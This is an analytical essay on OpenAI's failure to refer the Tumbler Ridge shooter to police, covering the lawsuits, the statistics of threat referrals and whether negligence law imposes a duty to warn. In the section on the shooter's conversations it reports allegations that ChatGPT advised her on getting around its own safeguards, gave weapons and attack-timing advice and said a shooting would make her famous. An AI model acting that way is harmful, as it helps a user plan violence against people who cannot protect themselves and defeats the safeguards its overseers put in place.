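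The request for a contact suggests that OpenAI had no direct contact at the RCMP. It had considered referring a Canadian user to the force in June, yet in February it was asking a politician's office how to reach them. It may only have wanted the right investigator. But O'Leary's letter promised to set up direct contacts with Canadian police, so even if OpenAI had decided to refer her in June, the referral might have been slow to reach anyone in Tumbler Ridge.

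The public learned about the account on Friday 20 February, ten days after the attack, when the *Journal* published its story and OpenAI confirmed the main facts. Some later reports give the wrong date for this disclosure. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) is timestamped 12:30 a.m. on 21 February, but that is in Universal Time, and it was still Friday evening in North America.

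### What OpenAI told Canada's government

Canada's federal government summoned OpenAI to Ottawa, where Solomon and three other ministers met its representatives on 24 February and left dissatisfied. According to CFJC Today's *Federal officials express ‘disappointment’ after OpenAI meeting over B.C. shooting*, Solomon said the company had presented no "substantial new safety measures" but would return with concrete proposals. The ministers and the company did not discuss the details of the shooting, which the police were still investigating. Solomon also said he expected companies to report credible warning signs quickly when public safety was at stake, rather than review them internally. Some internal review is unavoidable, however, because someone has to decide whether a sign is credible.

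O'Leary sent OpenAI's proposals two days later. The company would:

- continue to strengthen its referral criteria, with advice from the Canadian government and experts
- set up direct points of contact with Canadian police
- direct distressed users to help in their own country or region
- improve its detection of banned users who open new accounts, and periodically reassess the thresholds at which its software detects possible violence

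O'Leary also wrote that under its newer, more flexible criteria, which OpenAI published in April, the company would refer the account it banned in June 2025 "if it were discovered today".

O'Leary's statement is a significant concession. OpenAI maintains that its reviewers applied the old threshold correctly, but accepts that what they read would justify a call to the police under the rules it now prefers. The statement is hard to test because outsiders do not have the detailed criteria. O'Leary made it 16 days after the attack, to ministers who had just complained about the company's inaction.

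O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun working with outside experts on its criteria "several months ago" and had changed its referral protocol "over the past several months", so at least some of that work must have come before the attack. If the more flexible criteria were in force by, say, December 2025, OpenAI would have referred the June case to the police while there was still time to intervene, had someone reopened it.

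O'Leary did not say whether anyone had reviewed cases closed under the old threshold, and she did not commit to doing so. When a company lowers its threshold, there are past users whom it would now report but has not. Reviewing old cases would have been a much smaller task than scanning new conversations. The company could have started with accounts that it had banned for violence and considered referring, since reviewers had already read those conversations and found them serious.

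### The report of about ten other cases

In a second report relevant to whether the June decision was unusual, the *Wall Street Journal* said that OpenAI staff had reviewed about ten other cases and that lawyers had warned against over-reporting. AI Law Wiki's *News OpenAI Violence Reporting Failures May 2026* (2026), a secondary source, dates the report to 2 May 2026 and treats it as a sign of dissent inside OpenAI.

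If this is accurate, the outcome in June may have depended on a general attitude to referrals as well as on how a few managers read one teenager's messages. It would be useful to know how many of the ten cases went to the police. Eight referrals would suggest that Tumbler Ridge was a borderline case that was decided wrongly, while none would suggest that staff could hardly ever persuade the company to report.

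The lawyers' warning resembles the allegation about a precedent that the families filed three days before the report, but the two are not equivalent. A lawyer with no wish to hide anything about the product can advise a company not to report too many people, because a mistaken report may harm an innocent user or break a privacy law. The same advice could still make managers reluctant to approve a referral when their staff disagree.

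### The apology and the lawsuits

In March, Eby and the mayor of Tumbler Ridge, Darryl Krakowka, held what Eby called a "tough" conference call with O'Leary and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. CJDC-TV reported that, by Eby's account, Altman agreed to apologise to the town and to help develop recommendations for mandatory reporting of potentially harmful uses of AI. Mandatory reporting would give companies like OpenAI less discretion over whether to report.

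In an apology published in a local newspaper in late April, Altman wrote that he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police to the account it banned in June. DW reported that Eby called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient". Altman did not concede that OpenAI had broken its own rules or the law, and the company now denies in court that it had any duty to warn.

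The first families sued within a week. More survivors and school staff sued on 2 September, and the province announced its own suit on 21 September. British Columbia accuses OpenAI of failing to deliver promised reforms, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). The accusation seems too sweeping about the referral rules, because OpenAI had published its more flexible criteria by April and has since disclosed a quarterly number of referrals. Its promise to catch banned users who return addresses the failure that let this user carry on, but is harder to check from outside.

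### What ChatGPT refused and what it supplied

How OpenAI's conduct after the ban is judged now depends heavily on what ChatGPT told the shooter. The company initially withheld the conversations from the provincial government. On the day the province announced its suit, Attorney General Niki Sharma said OpenAI had refused to share them (Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

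Journalists obtained some of the conversations anyway. In September the American magazine *Mother Jones* published an investigation by Mark Follman, which the Canadian news site The Tyee republished as *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (Follman, 2026). Its most damaging finding was that the chatbot had advised the user on how to get around its own safeguards. Canada's government said the report raised "serious questions" about OpenAI. According to *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026), Follman was still seeking answers from the company in late September.

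Amended complaints made public on 8 December contain more of the conversations. The plaintiffs allege that between June 2025 and the attack she asked ChatGPT more than 100 questions about explosives and weapons, which it treated as routine. They also allege that it wrote scenes of mass killing closely resembling the attack and told her that carrying out a shooting would make her famous. They say none of these conversations was flagged for the police.

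OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting selectively. In its motion to dismiss, as described by Bot Mutiny, the company counts over 1,800 refusals by ChatGPT and over 500 suggestions that the user seek professional help. It also disputes the claim that updates in autumn 2025 made violent material easier to obtain. It says the newer versions gave her "safe completions", answers that stay within safety limits without refusing outright. She wrote that she disliked the updates and would use another AI model, and her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90 percent.

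The drop in her use of ChatGPT is fairly good evidence that the newer safeguards frustrated her. But ChatGPT may still have been useful to her, because the plaintiffs quote advice it gave about the timing of the attack less than three hours before she reached the school.

According to Hopkins (2026), a commentator, the new filing cites nearly 29,000 messages over more than a year. If about half of those were ChatGPT's replies, the 1,800 refusals OpenAI counted amount to roughly one request in eight. Whether that rate is high or low depends on how many of the other requests concerned violence and how many were about ordinary things like homework or films. OpenAI's count does not contradict the plaintiffs' examples, because a chatbot can refuse that many times and still provide serious help in a few conversations.

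The number of refusals may even weaken OpenAI's defence of its monitoring. Some refusals probably had nothing to do with violence, but if many did, ChatGPT repeatedly refused dangerous requests from a user OpenAI had already banned for violence, and nobody at the company noticed that she was back. A refusal withholds one answer, but it doesn't protect a possible victim if the user looks elsewhere and nobody at the company learns of the request.

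Outsiders may soon be able to check both sides' quotations. OpenAI asked the court to keep the conversations sealed, citing the continuing RCMP investigation and federal and British Columbia privacy laws. On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected a blanket seal, noting that neither the RCMP nor the province had asked for one. She allowed the parties to redact instructions for making weapons and references to living third parties. She put off ruling on the complete logs and gave the parties 14 days to file a motion on what should stay sealed. If those logs include the June 2025 conversations, readers could see what the dozen employees were arguing about.

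## How often threat reports are wrong and what errors cost

With hindsight, OpenAI should have called the police about the Tumbler Ridge shooter in June 2025. But with any looser threshold for calling the police, it would also have reported people who wrote similar things and never hurt anybody. Whether to loosen the threshold depends partly on how many such people there are.

### Why most alarms about rare events are false

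In an invented example, a chatbot has 1.2 billion users, 120 of whom are planning an attack. Its detector flags 90 percent of the planners and wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 of everyone else. That produces 108 true flags and about 120,000 false ones, because nearly all users are harmless. Reviewers then refer 80 percent of the true flags and 0.5 percent of the false ones to the police. That comes to about 86 planners and 600 harmless people, so roughly one referral in eight is correct. The company misses the other 34 planners because the software never flags 12 of them and reviewers dismiss 22.

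These reviewers are good at their job, since they throw out 199 of every 200 false flags. They still can't make up for the fact that harmless users outnumber planners by ten million to one. The ratio of true to false referrals is:

(planners × share the detector catches × share reviewers keep) ÷ (harmless users × share wrongly flagged × share of those that reviewers keep)

The table changes one assumption at a time.

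| Assumption | True referrals | False referrals | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 86 | 600 | 13% |
| 1,200 planners | 864 | 600 | 59% |
| 12 planners | 9 | 600 | 1% |
| Detector catches every planner | 96 | 600 | 14% |
| Detector catches 45% of planners | 43 | 600 | 7% |
| Detector wrongly flags 1 in 100,000 | 86 | 60 | 59% |
| Detector wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 | 86 | 6,000 | 1% |
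| Reviewers keep every true flag | 108 | 600 | 15% |
| Reviewers keep 0.05% of false flags | 86 | 60 | 59% |
| Reviewers keep 5% of false flags | 86 | 6,000 | 1% |

A company can make its threat reports much more accurate by flagging fewer harmless people. Catching more of the people planning harm improves accuracy only a little, because the company already catches most of them. Accuracy depends just as much on how many people are planning harm, which no company knows.

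In practice, reviewers have to demand more evidence to dismiss more false flags, which makes them dismiss more planners too. If they kept 0.05 percent of the false flags and half of the true ones, the company would refer 54 planners and 60 harmless people. Nearly half of its referrals would be right, but it would miss 66 planners instead of 34.

The example also divides people too neatly into dangerous and harmless. A man who plans no attack may still be stalking his ex-wife, and a visit to someone who turns out to be harmless may reveal that they badly need help.

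### How often attackers reveal their plans

A detector can only catch people who write something revealing. Threat researchers call it "leakage" when someone tells another person that they intend to do harm. *Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings* (Peterson, Erickson and colleagues, 2021) examines leakage in the histories of 170 people who carried out mass public shootings in the United States between 1966 and 2019. At least three people coded each case from public records such as diaries, social media posts, court transcripts and press reports.

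Of the 170 attackers, 79 had revealed an intention to do harm. Only 35 had specifically threatened a shooting, while the other 44 had talked about violence more generally. Most of the 79 told someone in person, and just 10 did so online. Young attackers were much more likely to reveal their intentions. Of the 21 aged 20 or under, 18 did so, as did 12 of the 13 who attacked schools below college level.

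Most of the earlier studies that Peterson and colleagues cite found higher rates, from 58 percent of 115 public mass shooters to 87 percent of the perpetrators in the 15 deadliest shootings. The 87 percent figure includes violent thoughts as well as intentions, which probably explains part of the gap.

All of these studies start from people who attacked. They estimate what share of attackers talk beforehand, but a company deciding whether to make a referral needs to know what share of people who talk like this go on to attack. That share must be far smaller, and it can't be calculated from data on attackers alone. The data also end in 2019, before people had chatbots to confide in. Some attackers may tell a chatbot what they would never tell a friend, but many people who will never hurt anyone may do the same.

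Other attackers give no warning until it is too late to stop them. The man who attacked the Tree of Life synagogue in Pittsburgh posted on the social network Gab, but *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack* identifies only one of his posts as leakage, which he wrote about a minute before he began. He had posted less during the preceding week and nothing the day before.

A company could therefore look for less explicit signs. *Leaking in Intimate Partner Homicide*, a systematic review, uses the broader term "leaking", which also covers fantasies, preparations and a preoccupation with earlier crimes. Peterson and colleagues warn that assessments focused on specific threats may miss chances to intervene, which supports OpenAI's decision not to require a stated target, means and timing. But the broader definition also produces more false flags, because it can include people such as crime novelists,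 who are preoccupied with earlier crimes too.

### How well professionals predict violence

Clinicians have tools for judging whether a patient or prisoner will become violent. *Hierarchical machine learning model integrating clinical history and nursing observations* cites a meta-analysis by Fazel and colleagues in which a median of about 41 percent of people rated high-risk later committed violence, while more than 90 percent of low-risk ratings were correct. Low-risk ratings are easy to get right when violence is rare, so the second figure is less impressive than it sounds. In the invented example, someone who declared every user harmless would be right 99.99999 percent of the time and would miss all 120 planners.

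A prison study shows both false alarms and missed threats. In *The Risk Screener Violence (RS-V)*, researchers rated prisoners retrospectively and compared the ratings with what happened over four months. Violent incidents involved 4.3 percent of the prisoners rated as low concern, 14.3 percent of those rated as moderate concern and 31.8 percent of those rated as serious concern. Violence was more common at higher levels of concern, but about two-thirds of the serious-concern group committed none in that time. The low-concern group was so large that it accounted for more than a quarter of the prisoners who were violent.

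About one prisoner in ten in that study was violent within four months, compared with one user in ten million in the invented example. *Violence risk assessment as a medical intervention* reports an argument by Szmukler and others that violence is so rare, even among people with mental disorders, that a highly accurate tool would mostly pick out people who would not be violent. The authorities may then restrict patients who posed no danger. In *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations*, Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues (2023) reviewed the evidence on the tools' use with people discharged from secure hospitals because its extent and quality were uncertain.

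Police and clinicians can improve on a company's guess by speaking to relatives, checking earlier call-outs and meeting the person. Rijo quotes OpenAI acknowledging in October that police, families and mental-health professionals have "critical authority, context and real-world reach". To extend the invented example, suppose that police enquiries clear 90 percent of the harmless people and leave officers worried about 90 percent of the planners. Of the 686 people referred, officers would still be worried about 78 planners and 60 others, so they would be right more often than not. This only works if they treat the referral as a reason to make enquiries and not as proof.

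### The farmer in Espírito Santo

The case of the Brazilian farmer whom OpenAI reported to the FBI shows what can happen when enquiries take too long. According to *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso* (Diniz, 2026), he asked ChatGPT how toxic substances affect the body and said he liked seeing people suffer. He also claimed that he had offered a man 50,000 to kill both him and his eight-year-old son, and said the man had refused because the victim would be a child.

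The case reached the state police on 16 June 2026. They arrested the farmer three days later as he was leaving home. By their account, he planned to kill the boy by 20 June.

The police searched his house and found four bottles of unidentified substances and a rope tied into a noose, according to InternetUA's *Бразильця заарештували після того, як він розповів ChatGPT, що хоче вбити сина* (2026), a translation of a BBC report. Brenno Andrade, head of the state's cybercrime police, said the search had confirmed everything the platform reported, but that seems too strong. A farmer may well keep unlabelled chemicals, and the investigators took the noose as a possible sign of suicide. They were still waiting for laboratory results and checking his phone to see whether he had really approached a hired killer.

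By 13 August the police had not finished their investigation and prosecutors had not charged him. A court released him after 54 days because the investigation had taken too long, so his release does not show whether he was dangerous. Under Brazilian law, a crime generally begins only when someone starts to carry it out. His lawyer, Pedro Paulo Pessi, told the BBC that everyone will have to go to prison if talking nonsense to a chatbot is a crime. Pessi maintains that his client did only that and never started to carry out a crime.

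Andrade confirmed the defence's complaint that OpenAI supplied only the farmer's side of the conversation. When the BBC asked why, OpenAI did not explain. Maíra Fernandes, a criminal lawyer, argues that nobody can properly assess the messages as evidence without the whole conversation.

The complaint is stronger at some stages than at others. An officer who learned on 16 June that a child might die by 20 June had good reason to act on the farmer's words alone, but a judge deciding whether to keep the farmer in prison for a seventh week also needed the replies.

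### What a mistaken report costs

Even a short police response can do harm. In September 2025, a 13-year-old boy in Florida asked ChatGPT how to kill his friend in the middle of class. The school's monitoring software, Gaggle, raised the alert, according to Geekflare's *Florida Teen Arrested After Asking ChatGPT About Killing His Friend*. The Western Journal reported that a deputy arrested the boy, who said he was "just trolling" a friend who had annoyed him. OpenAI was not involved in the alert, but an AI company could cause the same kind of arrest by reporting a user's words without enough context.

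In April 2026, a French police tactical unit arrested a 37-year-old man in Strasbourg who had asked ChatGPT how to get a gun to kill an intelligence agent. Particle News reports that the FBI had alerted France to the exchange. Police found no weapon, and prosecutors dropped the case because he had only asked an AI questions. He had a psychiatric history and was involuntarily hospitalized after his time in custody. It is hard to say whether the alert was a false alarm, because he may have needed care even though the raid was probably unnecessary.

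The OECD's *Fatal Police Shooting After AI-Driven Psychosis Involving ChatGPT* (2025) describes a 35-year-old man with schizophrenia and bipolar disorder who became attached to a persona that ChatGPT had generated and threatened OpenAI's staff. Police shot him dead during a violent episode. They were not responding to a company referral, but a referral could easily bring armed officers to someone in a similar state.

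Fear of the police may also stop people from saying anything. In a study by Peterson and colleagues, attackers who had received counselling had about seven times the odds of revealing their intentions, although with so few cases the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 25. The researchers interpret these disclosures as cries for help and warn that a badly chosen response will deter people from making them. They did not test this on chatbot users, so the size of the effect is unknown. If it is large, a company that reports more people could detect fewer attackers.

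OpenAI said in 2025 that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, which should reassure some users. But a user who wants to die and is angry at other people can't easily tell whether that policy will apply. Of the 79 attackers who revealed their intentions, 64 were suicidal beforehand or meant to die in the attack. The farmer wrote about his own death as well as his son's.

Mistaken reports will probably harm some people more than others. Someone who can't afford a therapist may tell a chatbot about violent thoughts instead, like the woman in Florida who said she used AI as a diary. A therapist is bound by confidentiality and trained to judge such thoughts. A mistaken police visit is also more dangerous for people with a severe mental illness and for anyone whose local police are quick to use force.

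### What silence costs

In a Florida case, a referral may have protected a possible victim. A 25-year-old man told ChatGPT that he would kill his ex-girlfriend by the end of the month, and he recorded details about the places she went. OpenAI reported him, and he received eight years' probation and two years of electronic monitoring, according to Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested*. His sentence doesn't prove that he would have killed her, and when police intervene early, it can be hard to tell whether they prevented a murder or responded to an empty threat.

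Tribuna Online's *Homem planejava matar Lula em conversa com ChatGPT* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI told Brazil's federal police about a man who had allegedly planned to shoot President Lula with a precision rifle. Unlike a president, who has bodyguards whether or not a company reports a threat, a threatened ex-girlfriend has no such protection and may not know she needs it.

The main argument on behalf of victims is that the person in danger didn't agree to the risk and can't take precautions against a threat she has never heard of. The company may be the only party besides the user that knows about it. A harmless user can explain himself to an officer and perhaps win compensation for a wrongful arrest, but someone who has been killed can't be compensated. If a company profits from private conversations with a billion people, it seems fair to ask it to act when one of them describes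 a killing.

Civil-liberties advocates can reply that the user has usually committed no crime. People need somewhere to voice ugly thoughts, often to get rid of them, and they can't do that freely if software scans every word for signs of danger. The company applies criteria the user can't see, and the user may never learn of a report or get a chance to correct it. Governments may also come to rely on private scanning, which the Constitution could restrict the US government from ordering. Fernandes fears that police could investigate anyone solely because of how an AI interpreted their words.

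Both arguments are strong, and choosing between them depends heavily on what the police do after a referral. In the invented example, if officers stopped half of the attacks they heard about, the company would refer about 14 harmless people for each attack prevented. Saving a life easily justifies 14 polite conversations on a doorstep, but 14 armed raids or seven-week detentions are much harder to justify.

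Patrícia Peck, a specialist in digital law, told the BBC that there is an ethical and sometimes a legal duty to act when there is a specific victim, the means to carry out the plan and an immediate risk. Despite her worries, Fernandes also thought OpenAI's decision in the farmer's case was understandable because the apparent target was an identifiable child.

### Steps between a ban and a police report

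A company can first change how the chatbot responds. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training the model to calm a conversation, refuse harmful details and direct the user to a crisis service or someone they trust. Another model writes short "safety summaries" of earlier chats, which OpenAI keeps for a limited time, so that ChatGPT can recognise a danger that builds over several conversations.

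In OpenAI's tests, safe responses to users who might harm others improved by 16 percent within long conversations and by 52 percent across separate ones. The company gave no starting rates, so it is unclear how often responses were safe before or after the improvement. The tests also measured what ChatGPT wrote in simulated conversations, not whether anyone was safer afterwards.

Telling a trusted contact involves someone who knows the user. A sister may know whether her brother is writing a thriller or has just bought a rifle. But relatives may be the targets. The Tumbler Ridge shooter killed her mother and half-brother first, and the farmer allegedly meant to kill his son. Before sharing anything, a company would need to rule out the contact as a possible victim, which is difficult if the user hasn't named a target.

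Mental-health crisis teams suit users who are distressed and have no obvious means of attack. Peterson and colleagues favour crisis intervention over punishment if disclosures are cries for help. A crisis team might have got the man in Strasbourg to hospital without a raid, but he had asked about a gun, so many teams would have wanted police nearby. A company must also find out which team serves the user's area, and some areas have none.

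A specialised intermediary could take over much of this work. It would receive cases from several companies, employ people trained in threat assessment, and decide whether to alert a crisis team, alert the police or do nothing. It might have connected the shooter's ChatGPT account with her alleged simulation of a mall shooting on Roblox. The American clearing house for child abuse material is a partial model, and France and Brazil already have national units that pass online alerts to local police. But an intermediary would take time to assess each case and would hold sensitive files on many innocent people. Companies might also send it far more cases than they now send to the police, because reporting to an intermediary would seem less drastic.

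### How to tell whether a threshold is well set

The number of referrals is of little use in judging whether a threshold is in the right place, and the number of arrests can be misleading. Police arrested the boy who was joking, and they might never arrest someone they talked out of an attack during an early visit. Records of what officers found in each case, such as a weapon, a written plan, a person in crisis or nothing at all, and of whether the visit hurt anyone would be more informative.

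The cases closest to the referral threshold matter most. Suppose the reviewers in the invented example loosen their standard and keep 90 percent of the true flags and 2 percent of the false ones. The company now refers 97 planners and 2,400 harmless people, so about one referral in 26 is right. The additional referrals are much less accurate than that average, because the company catches 11 more planners by reporting 1,800 more harmless people, or about 167 for each planner. Anyone judging OpenAI's looser criteria of April 2026 would want the same comparison, limited to cases the old threshold would have excluded.

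Missed attackers are harder to count. After every serious attack, companies could check whether the attacker had an account, whether software had flagged it and why nobody reported it. An independent auditor could also give old cases to new reviewers without telling them the original decision. If competent reviewers often disagree about the same conversation, the company needs clearer criteria before it can usefully change the threshold for reporting.

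## Whether negligence law obliges a company to warn

AI companies set their own thresholds for calling the police, but the families suing OpenAI want a court to hold the company to an outside standard. They rely mainly on negligence, which requires a plaintiff to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, breached it by acting unreasonably, and thereby caused their injury. Much of the legal argument about Tumbler Ridge is over whether OpenAI owed the victims a duty. If it didn't, the negligence claims fail, however bad the company's decision was.

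### The general rule and its exception

Under the common law, which judges develop through their decisions, nobody has a general duty to control another person's behaviour or to warn the people it endangers. If a man overhears a stranger planning a murder and does nothing, the victim's family can't sue him.

Judges make an exception if the defendant has a "special relationship" with either the dangerous person or the potential victim. A hospital, for example, must take reasonable care to control a patient who may hurt others.

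California's courts apply this exception in two steps, following the California Supreme Court's decision in *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021). A judge first asks whether a special relationship, or "some other set of circumstances", creates a duty to protect. If so, the judge asks whether policy considerations, such as the burden on the defendant, are reasons to limit that duty. The plaintiffs, athletes whose coach had sexually abused them, lost their claim against the United States Olympic Committee because they had not adequately alleged a special relationship, according to Justia's summary of the case.

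The law firm Horvitz & Levy, which represented another defendant in the case, notes that the court refused to let policy considerations alone create a duty. The Tumbler Ridge families therefore can't win under California law just by showing that a duty to warn would save lives and place little burden on companies.

### Tarasoff and the therapist's duty

OpenAI denies having the kind of duty that therapists have had since the California Supreme Court decided *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* in 1976. In August 1969, Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a university hospital in Berkeley, told his psychologist, Lawrence Moore, that he was going to kill a young woman when she came home from a summer in Brazil. He didn't name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff.

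Moore and two colleagues decided that Poddar belonged in a mental hospital for observation, and Moore asked the campus police for help. Officers detained Poddar, found him rational and released him when he promised to stay away from Tarasoff. Moore's superior, Harvey Powelson, then told staff to destroy Moore's notes and take no action to confine Poddar. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her on 27 October. The court took these facts from her parents' complaint and assumed they were true, because it was deciding only whether the parents could bring a case.

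The judges ruled that they could. If a therapist determines that a patient presents a serious danger of violence to someone else, or should have determined it by the standards of the profession, the therapist must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. That could mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking other steps. The therapists' relationship with Poddar was enough to create this duty, even though they had no relationship with Tarasoff.

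Professional societies objected that therapists' predictions of violence are more often wrong than right. The court replied that therapists need only exercise the ordinary skill of their profession, and that unnecessary warnings were "a reasonable price to pay" for the lives that warnings might save. Because patients often voice threats but rarely carry them out, the court said therapists should break confidence only when necessary to avert danger, and as discreetly as they can.

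In Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California, Justice Stanley Mosk agreed with the result only because the therapists had allegedly predicted the killing. He objected to holding therapists liable for failing to predict violence that their colleagues would have predicted, because he thought such predictions were inherently unreliable.

The Tarasoff case, like OpenAI's, also involved a disagreement between staff and a superior. The judges found Moore immune from liability for failing to get Poddar confined after Powelson overruled him. They described a duty to prevail over one's superior as "rather onerous" and did not decide whether such a duty existed. But Moore could still be liable for failing to warn Tarasoff. The families who sued in April named OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, as defendants, but not the staff who reviewed the account.

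### How California narrowed the duty

California's legislature later limited therapists' liability. Section 43.92 of the state's Civil Code, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, makes a therapist liable for failing to protect someone only if the patient has communicated "a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim or victims". A therapist who makes reasonable efforts to tell both the victim and the police has met the duty. According to *Back to the Past in California*, an article in a psychiatry and law journal, legislators intended such warnings to be one way to meet the duty, but not the only one.

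The warehouse worker in the earlier example said he meant to shoot his former supervisor but gave no date. A therapist who took that threat seriously would have to act, because the statute requires an identifiable victim but not a date. A chatbot company that received the same threat would have no duty under this statute, which applies only to psychotherapists.

The statute's limits on liability also apply only to psychotherapists. If a court extended *Tarasoff* to AI companies without adding similar limits, a company could be liable for missing a danger where a therapist would not be. Judges would probably avoid this odd result by refusing to extend the duty or by giving companies the same kind of limits.

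Even a duty with those limits might not cover the Tumbler Ridge decision. The plaintiffs would have to show that the messages from June 2025 contained a serious threat against identifiable people. According to Edelson PC (2026), the law firm that filed the first seven suits, the safety team concluded that the user posed a credible and specific threat to "real people". OpenAI says its reviewers found no credible and imminent planning. A school's pupils could count as an identifiable group, but prosecutors say that in January 2026, seven months after the review, the attacker suggested targeting her old school.

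### Whether a chatbot company resembles a therapist

The plaintiffs can argue that OpenAI does some of the things that led the court to impose a duty on therapists. People confide in ChatGPT, and the company's trained reviewers, with help from mental health experts, judge whether some of those people are dangerous. About a dozen employees discussed the Tumbler Ridge user. By then they knew something about her that her neighbours didn't, and she was more than an anonymous customer to them.

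A therapist agrees to treat a particular person and meets them, whereas OpenAI's reviewers have usually never spoken to the user. If opening an account created a special relationship, OpenAI would have one with more than a billion people, and email providers and search engines might have similar relationships with their users.

OpenAI can also cite the ruling on the campus police in *Tarasoff*. The officers had detained and questioned Poddar, yet the court found they had no special relationship with him or his victim and therefore no duty to warn her. OpenAI had much less contact with the Tumbler Ridge shooter than those officers had with Poddar.

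A court could take a middle position and find a special relationship only once a company's staff have investigated a particular user as a possible danger to others. This rule would cover the June 2025 review without covering every provider of an online account. It would still extend *Tarasoff* considerably, because investigating a stranger differs from treating a patient.

A relationship with the victim is usually even harder to establish, since the company may never have heard of her. A stalking case in San Francisco is an exception because the plaintiff had complained to OpenAI herself. Suing as Jane Doe, she alleges that ChatGPT helped her former partner produce fake psychological reports, which he used to harass her. OpenAI acknowledged that her report was "extremely serious and troubling", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*,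 but she alleges that it then took no action against his account. Edelson PC, which represents her, adds that the company's software had once flagged him for "mass casualty weapons", but that a human reviewer later restored his account.

If those allegations are true, OpenAI knew which user was dangerous and that Doe was at risk, and it had corresponded with her. A court could recognise a duty to Doe without recognising one to everyone a user might hurt.

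### Whether monitoring creates a duty

Someone with no duty to help can acquire one by starting to help. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of American common law that judges often follow, a person who takes on a task to protect others must do it with reasonable care if their carelessness increases the danger, if they have taken over a duty that someone else owed the victim, or if people rely on them. Suppose a driver stops at a crash and tells everyone else that she will call an ambulance. If they leave and she forgets, she may be liable, because one of them would otherwise have called.

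The plaintiffs can argue that OpenAI took on such a task when it began looking for violent users and deciding which ones to report. *Brown* does not rule out this argument, because a duty can come from circumstances other than a special relationship.

OpenAI has a good argument that nobody relied on its monitoring. The people of Tumbler Ridge didn't know the company was monitoring this user, so they can't have taken fewer precautions because of it. The police hadn't handed their work over to OpenAI either. The company can also argue that banning her left the town no worse off than if it had never monitored her.

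The plaintiffs could dispute that last point. The ban showed the user that OpenAI had noticed her, and ChatGPT later told her that the company had almost certainly not contacted the police. This may have reassured her or taught her to be more careful, but the plaintiffs would find it hard to prove that it made the attack more likely.

Future victims may have a stronger argument because OpenAI now states publicly that it notifies the police of imminent and credible risks. It had not yet published this policy in June 2025. A headteacher who learns that ChatGPT has banned a pupil for violent messages might now reasonably assume that the police know. If OpenAI had carelessly failed to tell them, the headteacher's inaction would be evidence of reliance. OpenAI could reduce its risk of liability by promising less, which would be unfortunate because the rule is meant to protect people.

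### When the product adds to the danger

Plaintiffs don't need to show a special relationship if the defendant's own conduct created the danger. *Tarasoff* restates the ordinary rule that people owe a duty of care to everyone "foreseeably endangered" by what they do. It cites *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), in which the same court upheld a verdict against a radio station whose contest broadcasts had encouraged teenagers to race across Los Angeles to find a disc jockey. Two of them forced another driver off the road and killed him.

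The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs want the court to see ChatGPT in a similar way. *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes their lawyer, Jay Edelson, as saying, "This is technology where the chatbot is helping plan murders." The April complaints allege negligence, aiding and abetting, and product liability, which can make a company responsible for harm caused by a defective product. *Mother Jones* reported one of the more serious allegations about the product, that ChatGPT had told the shooter how to make a 3D-printed gun.

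OpenAI can reply that ChatGPT often refused her, that she alone decided to kill, and that she could have found such information elsewhere, though this last point depends on which answers she used. Aiding and abetting is probably the hardest claim to prove, since it generally requires the defendant to know about the wrongdoing it assists. OpenAI says it didn't know about her second account until after the attack, and a court is unlikely to treat a chatbot's processing of her messages as the company's knowledge.

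A jury could find ChatGPT defective without deciding that anyone should have called the police. But a person who creates a danger must usually take reasonable steps to prevent the harm, which may include giving a warning. If ChatGPT had already made an attack more likely by June 2025, the plaintiffs could argue that OpenAI should have given one, without comparing the company to a therapist. That argument is harder to make because most of the weapons advice they cite appears to date from after the ban.

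### Foreseeability and causation

The *Tarasoff* judges called foreseeability the most important consideration in deciding whether a duty exists, but left open whether foreseeability alone could create a duty to warn. *Brown* has largely settled that it cannot when the defendant did not create the risk. The employees' alarm in June 2025 is therefore better evidence that OpenAI acted unreasonably than that it owed the victims a duty.

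The plaintiffs must also show that a referral would probably have prevented the shooting. The RCMP would have had to take the report seriously and act in a way that still had an effect eight months later. Suppose a jury finds an 80 percent chance that officers would have visited, a 70 percent chance that a visit would have led them to keep the family's guns, and a 60 percent chance that keeping the guns would have stopped the attack. Although each step is likely, the chance of all three is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 34 percent, which falls short of "more likely than not".

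A visit could have prevented the attack in other ways, such as getting her treatment or alerting her family, so the true figure could be higher. Both sides can cite the history of the guns, since police had held some of them but say they never seized the main weapon used at the school. *Tarasoff* shows that police may hear about a danger, question the right man and let him go.

OpenAI could also argue that the shooter's crime was an independent cause of the deaths. Courts are usually reluctant to accept this defence when the risk of such a crime is the reason the defendant should have been careful.

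### Whether liability would discourage monitoring

If a company has a duty to warn only about threats its staff have seen, it can avoid the duty by having them look at fewer conversations. A therapist can't do this, because treating patients requires listening to them, but a chatbot company can run its service without any human reading what users write.

A company could keep monitoring but change how it did so. Its lawyers could tell reviewers not to write "credible threat" in a file, or its managers could have software ban violent users automatically so that no employee assessed them. Victims would then have less protection than under OpenAI's present system, even though the law had created a duty to protect them.

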